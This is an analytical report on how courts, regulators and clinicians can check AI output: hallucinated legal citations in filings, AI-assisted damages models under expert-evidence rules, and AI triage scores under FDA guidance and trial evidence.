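Another possibility is that fake citations are giving way to subtler errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as observing in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Harvey's tests show that current models make such mistakes. Neither source compares how common these errors were at different times, so they show that subtle errors occur but not that they are increasing.

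The falling count isn't enough to settle this, because the database includes only incidents that courts explicitly detected, as Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes. Subtle errors are much easier to miss. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where lawyers had cited cases that didn't support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or didn't contain the quoted words. The court began drafting an order about them, then waited to see the other side's filing, which flagged one quotation.

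It may have noticed more faults than it mentioned, and one motion is a tiny sample. But suppose readers catch nine in ten fake cases and one in eight misstated ones. If a better model replaced 100 fake cases with 100 misstated ones, the number of errors readers caught would fall from 90 to about 13, even though the courts would be no better off. Charlotin's database records whether each decision concerns fabricated or misrepresented material, so someone could track the mix over time. A rising share of misrepresentations would be good evidence for the theory, but a flat share would be weaker evidence against it, since the database misses most of the errors that readers miss.

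### *Leiske v. Kidd*

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in the Delaware Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees, a lawyer manually replaced a conspicuous error with a subtle one. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' counsel admitted using generative AI to revise the text, blamed a paralegal's review for the failure to check the citations, and filed a corrected brief.

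The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) notes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find, because a text search of *Perconti* for the quoted words would have exposed it, but now someone had to read the opinion.

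When the defendants objected again, counsel wrote that the authorities "are real" and supported the arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Will replied in July that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations. She ordered the lawyer who signed the brief, and his firm, to explain why she should not sanction them.

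That lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee (Brinsa, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, 2026). He was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. He left a junior attorney and a paralegal to check the citations. In November the court fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

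Other lawyers have botched their corrections. In June 2026, Masnick reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that cited more of them. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from an AI platform.

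### Why lawyers didn't look

Under the proposal, the fake citations in Charlotin's database needed no further explanation. The lawyers who filed them could have caught them with almost no effort, so a lack of information about the output did not cause the failure.

Some lawyers didn't know there was anything to check. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes a senior associate at the firm Buchalter who pasted parts of a brief into Microsoft Copilot to improve the writing. He didn't realise that it had inserted two cases that don't exist. A list of the citations Copilot had added would have been enough to warn him. The AI in *Leiske* was also revising a text. When an AI edits a document, the most useful thing it can supply is a record of its changes.

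Checking only a few citations can also give false comfort. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, a lawyer who looks up three citations will find that all three are real about 82% of the time, but a brief with 20 citations has roughly a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. These figures assume that fakes occur independently, though they probably cluster. Looking up all 20 citations is quick, but reading the cases closely could take days, and lawyers who put off the reading may put off the lookup as well.

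The threat of sanctions gives lawyers less incentive to check citations than headlines suggest. In the citation example, a lawyer should do the $10 lookup if a wrong citation would personally cost them about $611 or more. The expected cost of a $2,500 fine reaches that amount only if a fake citation has at least a 24% chance of leading to one. Harm to the lawyer's reputation and client adds to the incentive, but judges who find errors don't always impose a fine. Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer whose unchecked AI errors had taken up the other side's time.

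Lawyers can't count on someone else to check their filings. The ABA Journal reported that a California court refused to award fees to the opponents of a lawyer who had cited fake cases, because they had failed to detect the fakes themselves. In Georgia, an appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that relied on cases an AI had apparently invented (Belanger, 2025, *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

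A rule based on how easily the output can be checked must therefore also require evidence that someone checked it. A lawyer's word is poor evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a judge who found a lawyer's claim to have opened every case in full and compared each quoted passage "word-for-word" with the official text not credible, because his filings contained so many misrepresentations. Will's order in *Leiske* asked for more specific evidence, including a timeline of how the firm used the AI, the instructions to the paralegal, the verification tools and whether any attorney had read the cited text. The firm could provide this without explaining how the model works internally. But Will could ask for it only after the other side had caught the errors.

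Courts could check for fake citations without relying on anyone's diligence by running every filing through an automatic lookup when it arrives. The Free Law Project's tool already handles whole briefs, and Charlotin has built his own checker. A clerk would still have to examine any citations the software couldn't match.

To guard against misstated cases, a court could require each citation to include the exact words that support the point. That would undo the edit in *Leiske*. Software could confirm that the words are in the opinion, and a reader would only have to judge whether they support the argument. A lawyer who cited *Perconti* for the point about fiduciaries would have had no words to quote.

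## What must accompany an AI-built damages model in court?

A damages model estimates the position a claimant would have been in if the defendant had done nothing wrong, and compares it with the claimant's actual position. Nobody can observe that hypothetical position, so the estimate can't be confirmed even afterwards. The expert also can't make it easier to check by quoting the words it relies on, as a lawyer can with a citation.

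### A lost-profits example

Suppose that a supplier breaks its contract with a bakery. The bakery had sales of $1,000,000 the year before, and it sells $800,000 in each of the next five years. It would have kept 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. If its sales would otherwise have grown at a rate *g* each year, its lost profit over the five years, ignoring interest, is

0.4 × {$1,000,000 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + (1 + *g*)³ + (1 + *g*)⁴ + (1 + *g*)⁵] − $4,000,000}.

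| Assumed growth per year | Sales without the breach, five years | Lost profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $5,000,000 | $400,000 |
| 2% | $5,308,121 | $523,248 |
| 5% | $5,801,913 | $720,765 |
| 8% | $6,335,929 | $934,372 |

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check a row of this table in a few minutes. Choosing between the rows is much harder because it requires the bakery's earlier accounts, figures from similar bakeries, and some idea of whether the ovens could have handled the extra orders. The difference between 2% and 8% is worth about $411,000.

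A worked trail lets the other side see where to disagree, although it doesn't establish the growth rate. The supplier's expert can change that rate from 8% to 2% in one cell and tell the court how much the total changes. The expert couldn't do this with only the total, because $934,372 could come from 8% growth and a 40% profit margin, or from 5% growth and a margin of about 52%. The supplier would need different evidence to rebut each.

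In a damages model, an AI can do the arithmetic, which anyone with the inputs can repeat, or it can supply an assumption, for example by predicting the bakery's growth from the sales of thousands of other shops.

### What Rule 702 requires

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not:

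1. the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not." Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, which a jury considers after hearing the evidence, rather than as conditions for admitting it. Under the amended rule, a judge who finds that an expert has no adequate basis for 8% growth should exclude the opinion rather than leave the jury to discount it.

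Courts often judge a method's reliability by the factors the Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has gone through peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or bare assertion. Experts may rely on experience, but they have to explain how it leads to their conclusion. An expert who repeats a chatbot's number but can't derive it is offering a bare assertion.

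Some states use a different test. New York follows *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires that the relevant field generally accept the method.

### *Matter of Weber*

The New York court in the trust case described at the start applied *Frye*. Owen Weber, the beneficiary, objected that his aunt, the trustee, had kept a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. His expert, Charles Ranson, assumed that she could have sold it at the end of 2004, cleared $250,000 and put the money into the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund.

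Ranson couldn't remember his Copilot prompt, name Copilot's sources, or explain how it worked. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Surrogate Jonathan Schopf noted that the first of three answers he got from Copilot himself, $949,070.97 by January 2021, differed from Ranson's number.

The three answers were close together, and the assumptions behind them matter far more. Growth from $250,000 to $949,070.97 works out at about 8.6% a year. At that steady rate, money invested from January 2008, when the court held that the trust became responsible for the house, would have reached only about $736,000. The wrong start date is therefore worth roughly $213,000. (The real fund didn't grow steadily, so the true difference would be another number.)

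Schopf found other faults that no explanation of how Copilot works would have revealed. Ranson had no market evidence that anyone would have bought the house before 2022, and his damages report left out the house's sale that year for $485,000. He chose a fund that the trustee might never have picked instead of using the funds that the trust already held. He also didn't know the difference between two legal measures of damages. "Lost profit" is what the sale proceeds would have earned elsewhere, while "lost capital" is the property's total cost minus its final sale price. Schopf would have applied lost capital if he had found any breach of duty, and under that measure the trust had lost nothing.

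Where Ranson did set out his figures, the judge could work with them. Schopf calculated that keeping and selling the house had made the trust a profit of $174,077.76, by subtracting Ranson's operating loss of $149,643.92 from the $323,721.68 of reinvested sale proceeds. That seems to count all the reinvested proceeds as profit, although the house was already worth something when the trust received it. Schopf also criticised Ranson for assuming closing costs of $20,000 when the real sale cost $38,070. But the house sold for much more than the $270,000 Ranson apparently assumed. The real costs were about 7.8% of the sale price and his estimate was about 7.4% of his assumed price, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Readers can find these problems in the judge's reasoning only because the numbers are written down.

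Ranson testified that the standard analysis in his industry would have been too costly because it meant going through about 216 investment statements. Schopf was unconvinced. He calculated from Ranson's fees, which were at least $35,092.50 and perhaps $50,092.50, that the expert had billed 45 to 65 hours for seven pages of reports and a video appearance.

The judge also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It answered "you bet", then said experts should verify any calculation before a court used it. Schopf took this as a sign that its developers recognised the need for supervision. But a chatbot's answer about its own reliability isn't a test of it, so Copilot's reply is weak evidence of anything, as were ChatGPT's assurances about *Varghese*.

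Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing, whose scope the judge decides. He had already rejected Ranson's calculations on other grounds, so this holding didn't change the result. The holding seems too broad. If Ranson had supplied the fund's yearly returns and a formula, the trustee's lawyers could have redone the calculation in a few minutes without knowing how Copilot worked. A hearing makes more sense when the AI has supplied something nobody can recompute.

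### When the opinion stands without the AI

A few months after *Weber*, Judge Gary Brown, a federal judge in New York, allowed an expert who had also used a language model. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc*, the buyer of a splitting maul, an axe for splitting wood, claimed that its design was defective. The seller moved to exclude the buyer's expert under Rule 702, and Brown denied the motion. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, the expert wrote his report from decades of experience and only then used the model to confirm his conclusions.

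Ranson, too, used AI only as a cross-check, so the order of work can't be the whole difference between the two cases. A better test is what remains without the AI's contribution. In *Weber*, the court would have a calculation with the wrong dates, while in *Ferlito* it would still have an experienced witness's reasons for thinking the tool was badly designed, and the other side could question him about them.

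If an expert's opinion still holds after the AI's output is removed, the expert shouldn't have to explain the AI at all. But if the expert tells the jury that an AI agreed, that agreement becomes part of the evidence, and it has little value without a record of how often the system agrees with people who are wrong.

### A patent's importance, scored by machine learning

In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a Delaware patent case, AI supplied assumptions to the defendant's damages expert, who used two commercial tools to help value eight patents. Derwent scored each patent's importance relative to other patents, and IPlytics scored its competitive impact. Secretariat's *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025) reports that Judge Richard Andrews excluded the testimony in March 2025.

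*How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes how the two tools failed for different reasons. The expert couldn't explain how Derwent calculated its scores. The judge found this especially worrying because Derwent's machine learning had apparently named the wrong owner for the patents in the case. An owner's name is easy to look up, so the mistake gave him a simple reason to doubt a score he couldn't look up.

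With IPlytics, the expert did understand the calculation. But he had given its input factors equal weight without any reason connecting them to a patent's value, and the judge thought at least one factor, the number of inventors, was a dubious sign of value. If a patent scores 80 on one factor and 20 on another, equal weights give it 50, while weights of 90% and 10% give it 74. Both results are calculated correctly, and a complete description of the software wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

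The expert therefore needed to explain the choice of weights as well as the tool. Evidence from real transactions might have justified that choice, for instance by showing that patents with more inventors sell for more.

### Fake references in expert reports

Most experts who have got into trouble over AI made the cruder mistake of submitting fake citations, as some lawyers have. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general defended a law against election deepfakes with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor. Brewster's *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* quotes the judge on "the irony" that an expert on AI and misinformation had cited articles an AI had made up. In a more recent case, *LeDoux v. Outliers*, the plaintiff's lawyer admitted a role in preparing the expert reports, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*.

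| Case | Mistake in the expert's report | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* (Minnesota, January 2025) | Two articles that don't exist and one with the wrong authors | The judge excluded the whole declaration |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (California, May 2025) | Claude, formatting the references, gave a real article a false title and authors | The judge struck one paragraph and gave the rest less credit |
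| *Khoury v. Intermountain* (Utah, August 2025) | Apparently many misquotations and false references, which emerged when lawyers questioned the expert | The court paused the case, which ended in dismissal before it ruled on the expert |
| *LeDoux v. Outliers* (Washington State, August 2026) | Several made-up references | The judge excluded the expert, and the plaintiff lost without a trial |

These judges used an easy check to decide how far to trust work that was hard to check, without having to evaluate the expert's method. That is sensible up to a point. For example, if 20% of experts are careless, and 30% of careless experts' reports contain a fake reference but only 1% of careful experts' reports do, then finding a fake reference raises the chance that the expert was careless from 20% to 88%.

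A clean list of references does much less to reassure, since it lowers that chance only to 15%. It is also almost no evidence of whether a bakery would have grown at 8%. As AI tools make up fewer references, judges will lose a convenient warning sign, because damages models with bad assumptions will cite real sources.

The judge in *Concord* seems right to have struck only one paragraph of the expert's declaration. The reference linked to a real article and the mistake happened during formatting, so it gave little reason to doubt the rest of the expert's work.

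### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

An expert who relies on an AI damages model already has to satisfy Rule 702. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI's output without an expert, for example through a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. In May 2025, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output.

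Public comment closed in February 2026, and opinion was divided. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, trial lawyers worried that the rule would cover routine material such as location data, while the Department of Justice thought it addressed a speculative problem. The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not send it forward, and the committee above it took no action in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that autumn that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

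Rule 707 is therefore not in force or close to it, and the committee has agreed that the revised draft would need another round of public comment. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, suggests instead treating an AI's statements as hearsay, like those of a person who isn't in court. Bellin agrees that existing rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable, so whether either proposal is adopted matters little for a damages model supported by an expert.

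The redraft still shows what the judges and lawyers on the committee think should accompany an AI output. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying draft note, judges would consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side has learned enough about how and why the system works.

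The note also says that when nobody can explain a system, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. In this report's terms, a system record can replace a mechanism account.

### Trail, record or mechanism?

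The cases suggest that courts mainly want to see the steps from the evidence to the opinion. Ranson's lost prompts, the missing taxes and fees, and the unexplained weights in *Jackson* were all gaps in those steps. Dyer and colleagues therefore advise experts to keep a record of the AI tools they use, with every prompt and output.

Prompts belong in the trail because their wording can introduce an assumption. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, gives an example from Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind Ontario's proposed rules. Asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues gives a materially different result from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. Under the proposal, a judge could ask for the AI system's name, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence that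 it is valid and reliable. Lawyers could withhold prompts that reveal their strategy, but the judge could then refuse to admit the evidence.

Judges sometimes ask for what sounds like an account of the AI's mechanism. Schopf complained that he had no objective understanding of how Copilot works, and Andrews wanted to know how Derwent arrived at its scores. The inputs and the formula would have been enough for the calculation in *Weber*, and a list of the factors and their weights would have been a good start for Derwent. Neither judge needed a description of the computation inside a neural network.

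A learned prediction, by contrast, may have no formula short enough for anyone to follow. If a neural network predicts that the bakery would have grown by 5% a year, the trail can show what data went in and how the 5% entered the damages calculation, but it can't justify the 5%, so the court needs a system record for that.

The model's error is hard to measure directly because nobody can observe how the bakery would have grown without the breach. An expert can instead test the model on bakeries that suffered no breach, by withholding their last five years of sales, having the model predict them, and comparing the predictions with the actual sales. If the predicted growth rates are typically wrong by up to three percentage points, the court should read the model's 5% growth estimate as between 2% and 8%, and the damages as between about $523,000 and $934,000.

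Giving that range is more honest than giving a figure to the nearest dollar, but it leaves the judge or jury with a wide choice. The record would also be less relevant if the tested bakeries were city chains and the claimant had one shop in a village. A score like Derwent's is difficult to test even in this way, because nobody later observes "importance". Its makers would have to test it against something else, such as sale prices or licence fees.

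### Who pays for the check

In most of the cost model, whoever uses an explanation also pays for it. In litigation, the claimant pays to prepare the workbook and the defendant pays an expert to check it, while the judge benefits from the check without paying for it. In American courts, each side normally bears its own expert's fees whatever the result.

A defendant facing a million-dollar claim has a strong reason to check the workbook, whereas an employer may struggle to get its staff to do so. The defendant's expert looks for errors that make the claim too large, and the claimant's expert has already looked for those that make it too small. The judge then only has to decide whether each alleged error is real, which is usually much easier than finding it. Some AI researchers hope that debates between AI systems will help human judges in a similar way. Paid critics also raise trivial objections,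 which the judge still has to separate from the serious ones.

But the claimant gains if the model is difficult to check. An expert could hand over a workbook with hundreds of unlabelled sheets, or a printout of results without the formulas, and leave the other side to pay for hours of reconstructing the model. Courts can counter this by requiring a working file with labelled assumptions. The claimant has a strong reason to comply, because the court may otherwise exclude the expert, and losing the expert can mean losing the case, as it did in *LeDoux*.

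The arrangement fails for small claims. In the earlier damages example, the workbook has a 20% chance of containing an error, and a $15,000 check catches 90% of errors. If an error accounts for half of the claim, checking saves the defendant 9% of the claim on average, so it is worthwhile only for claims above about $167,000. A defendant facing a smaller claim would do better to skip the check, even though one claim in five is wrong.

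Proskauer reports a similar objection to Rule 707, that needing expensive technical experts would favour litigants with more money. Requiring clearer workings has the opposite effect for a defendant, because it makes the model cheaper to check. If clear labels and live formulas cut the cost of checking to $5,000, a check becomes worthwhile for claims above about $56,000.

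## What can a medical triage score explain in the time available?

Triage means ranking patients by urgency so that the sickest get treatment first. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to review what they know about a patient and choose an urgency category. AI triage tools assess urgency from the patient's answers or medical record, and usually give a risk score or a recommendation such as "go to the emergency department now."

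Nobody can look up the right answer during triage. Tests may provide it hours later, but if the patient goes home, the hospital may never learn it. Treatment can also hide it, since a patient who recovers after early antibiotics may or may not have been in danger. Nurses also make mistakes. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, cites error rates of 14.5% to 33%, so an AI tool could be wrong fairly often and still be an improvement.

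### A thousand patients

As an illustration, suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 20 have an emergency. An AI tool flags 90% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the other patients (its specificity), and a nurse needs three minutes to check each patient.

| | Emergencies | Other patients | Total | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 | 5.8 hours |
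| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 | 44.2 hours |

Only 16% of the tool's flags are correct, but a nurse who works through them finds an emergency every 19 minutes on average. Finding one among the cleared patients takes about 22 hours. As with the search for a graph colouring, only positive results are easy to check, because confirming that the tool missed nobody means reassessing all 884 cleared patients.

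Nurses don't have the hours to check every cleared patient, though the checks might be worth the money. If a nurse's time costs $60 an hour, finding each missed emergency costs about $1,300, which is less than the harm that many of them would do. A full check would also save no work, because three minutes is about as long as it takes to triage a patient from scratch. The cleared patients are therefore in the third regime, where no explanation of a single output makes it checkable in time.

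The hospital can look for missed emergencies in less time by lowering the threshold for a flag. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 80%. The tool then flags 215 patients and misses one emergency instead of two. Checking the 99 extra flags takes about 5 hours, compared with 22 hours to find the same patient by rechecking people the tool had cleared.

### The FDA's independent-review test

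American law makes a clinician's ability to check software part of the test for whether it counts as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how it reads the exemption in final guidance from January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). As the FDA interprets the statute, exempt software has to meet four criteria:

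1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

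The FDA recommends that software makers meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians which inputs the software needs, how they developed it, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or corrupted data. Most of this is a system record plus a short worked trail. The FDA doesn't ask for a mechanism account, but it does want clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

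One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Although the clinician has plenty of time, the software fails the fourth criterion because its makers don't adequately disclose the inputs, how the cases were distributed across sites and groups of patients, or the variables that most influenced a recommendation.

The FDA holds that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth criterion, however well it discloses the basis for its output, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review that basis. Its examples include an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre and an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals can still use such software, but it remains a device. The FDA can therefore require evidence that it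 is safe and effective, and the FDA's review of that evidence in effect replaces the clinician's check of each output.

The 2026 revision moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the approach is otherwise unchanged and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical." At a March town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that use in acute care doesn't by itself determine whether a decision is time critical. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails, but some other 24-hour predictions might pass. Software built on a large language model can also pass if it lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

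The rule makes sense for a sepsis alarm, but it is harder to apply to a prediction about tomorrow, because a doctor can read a page of evidence in much less than a day. The FDA argues that urgency increases automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, but it cites only a 2004 conference paper. A clearer test would compare the time a check takes with the time left before someone has to act. Developers could pass this test by making the check faster.

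### Explanations and faulty advice

Even when no patients are waiting, explanations may not protect clinicians from a faulty AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using written cases of acute respiratory failure. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that each saw nine cases, and that 226 clinicians got AI predictions with explanations while 231 got predictions alone. The explanations showed which parts of an image had influenced the model.

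Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, but fell 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not reduce this harm. If both effects carried over to a hospital, the AI would make clinicians less accurate overall once more than about 28% of patients got biased predictions.

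The result fits Fok and Weld's theory, because knowing which part of an image a model used doesn't tell a clinician whether the patient has pneumonia. Other explanations might still help. For example, a clinician who learns that a prediction depends on a breathing rate of 30 can check that rate by counting the patient's breaths.

*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a linear model from 2020, for which it was easy to calculate how much each factor contributed to a prediction. The paper notes that clinicians could discount a prediction if they saw that the recorded respiratory rate was wrong. They could also allow for context the model lacked, since it couldn't distinguish patients who used a breathing machine for sleep apnoea from those who needed one for respiratory failure. These are the developers' observations, and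 they don't show how often clinicians caught such errors.

Such explanations could also reduce the burden of false alarms. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other care providers assessed 362 sepsis alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said that an alert had led them to change a patient's care. The review suggests that listing the variables behind an alert may help clinicians tell a real problem from an artefact. In the example with 1,000 patients, cutting each check from three minutes to one would reduce the time spent checking flags from about 6 hours to 2. Faster checks would not help catch the two missed emergencies, because those patients trigger no alert.

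### When the explanation contains the warning sign

Some AI triage advice comes with reasons that would help a nurse reject it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a health service that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. In one case, a man with asthma had used his inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly high, "an early sign you're not ventilating well," but usually told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One reason it gave was that he was "still speaking in full sentences."

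The physicians who set the reference answers had classed this case as an emergency. An experienced nurse might spot the mistake in seconds, because the explanation puts the warning sign next to the wrong conclusion. A patient at home would probably find the explanation reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only the chatbot, so they can't say how either would respond. Still, the example shows why the same explanation can be adequate in a professional tool and dangerous in a consumer one.

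*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. When chatbots underrated a psychiatric emergency, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating severely or could no longer keep themselves safe, but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't currently violent.

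Confidence ratings saved work in Ahuja's study of financial documents, but they didn't help in the psychiatric test. The chatbots rated their confidence "high" for 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underrated, so a nurse who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed all 23.

### A randomised trial as a system record

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is the strongest example of an AI system's track record replacing some of the checking. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

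Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. The reduction implies that about one mammogram in eight got a second reading. Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The main test was therefore how many women were diagnosed with cancer after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years. These "interval cancers" are often aggressive and are the closest equivalent in screening to the emergencies a triage tool misses.

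| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.88 between the two interval cancer rates, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if it was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval falls just within that limit. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031).

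A health service can reasonably adopt the method on this evidence without an explanation for each score. However, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test leaving results to the AI alone. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the benefit of those marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers.

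To build the record, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women and waited two years for cancers to appear, and the main comparison was still based on just 175 interval cancers. An emergency department would also have to follow many patients to get enough cases. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, it would need around 100 emergencies. At 20 emergencies per 1,000 patients, it would have to find out what happened to 5,000 people, including those it sent home.

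### What chatbot triage tests measure

Most evaluations of AI triage use written cases, which are much cheaper than a trial. Their results depend heavily on the cases and on how researchers score the answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. All 64 responses concerned either asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The researchers presented each condition with and without measurements such as laboratory results, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore good evidence of a problem with the first two conditions, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

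In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other AI models. They compared the original test's format, which required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, with more natural formats.

| Form of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies underrated |
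| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer marked wrong had recommended same-day care, which the scoring system treated as "within 24–48 hours." In a separate test on an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. So a hospital or regulator that relies on a system record needs to know whether the test resembled the way people will use the tool.

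An error rate in one direction also means little without the rate in the other. A tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would never underrate an emergency, but it would be useless for triage. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test underrated only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but in 763 of their 786 errors they recommended care that was too urgent.

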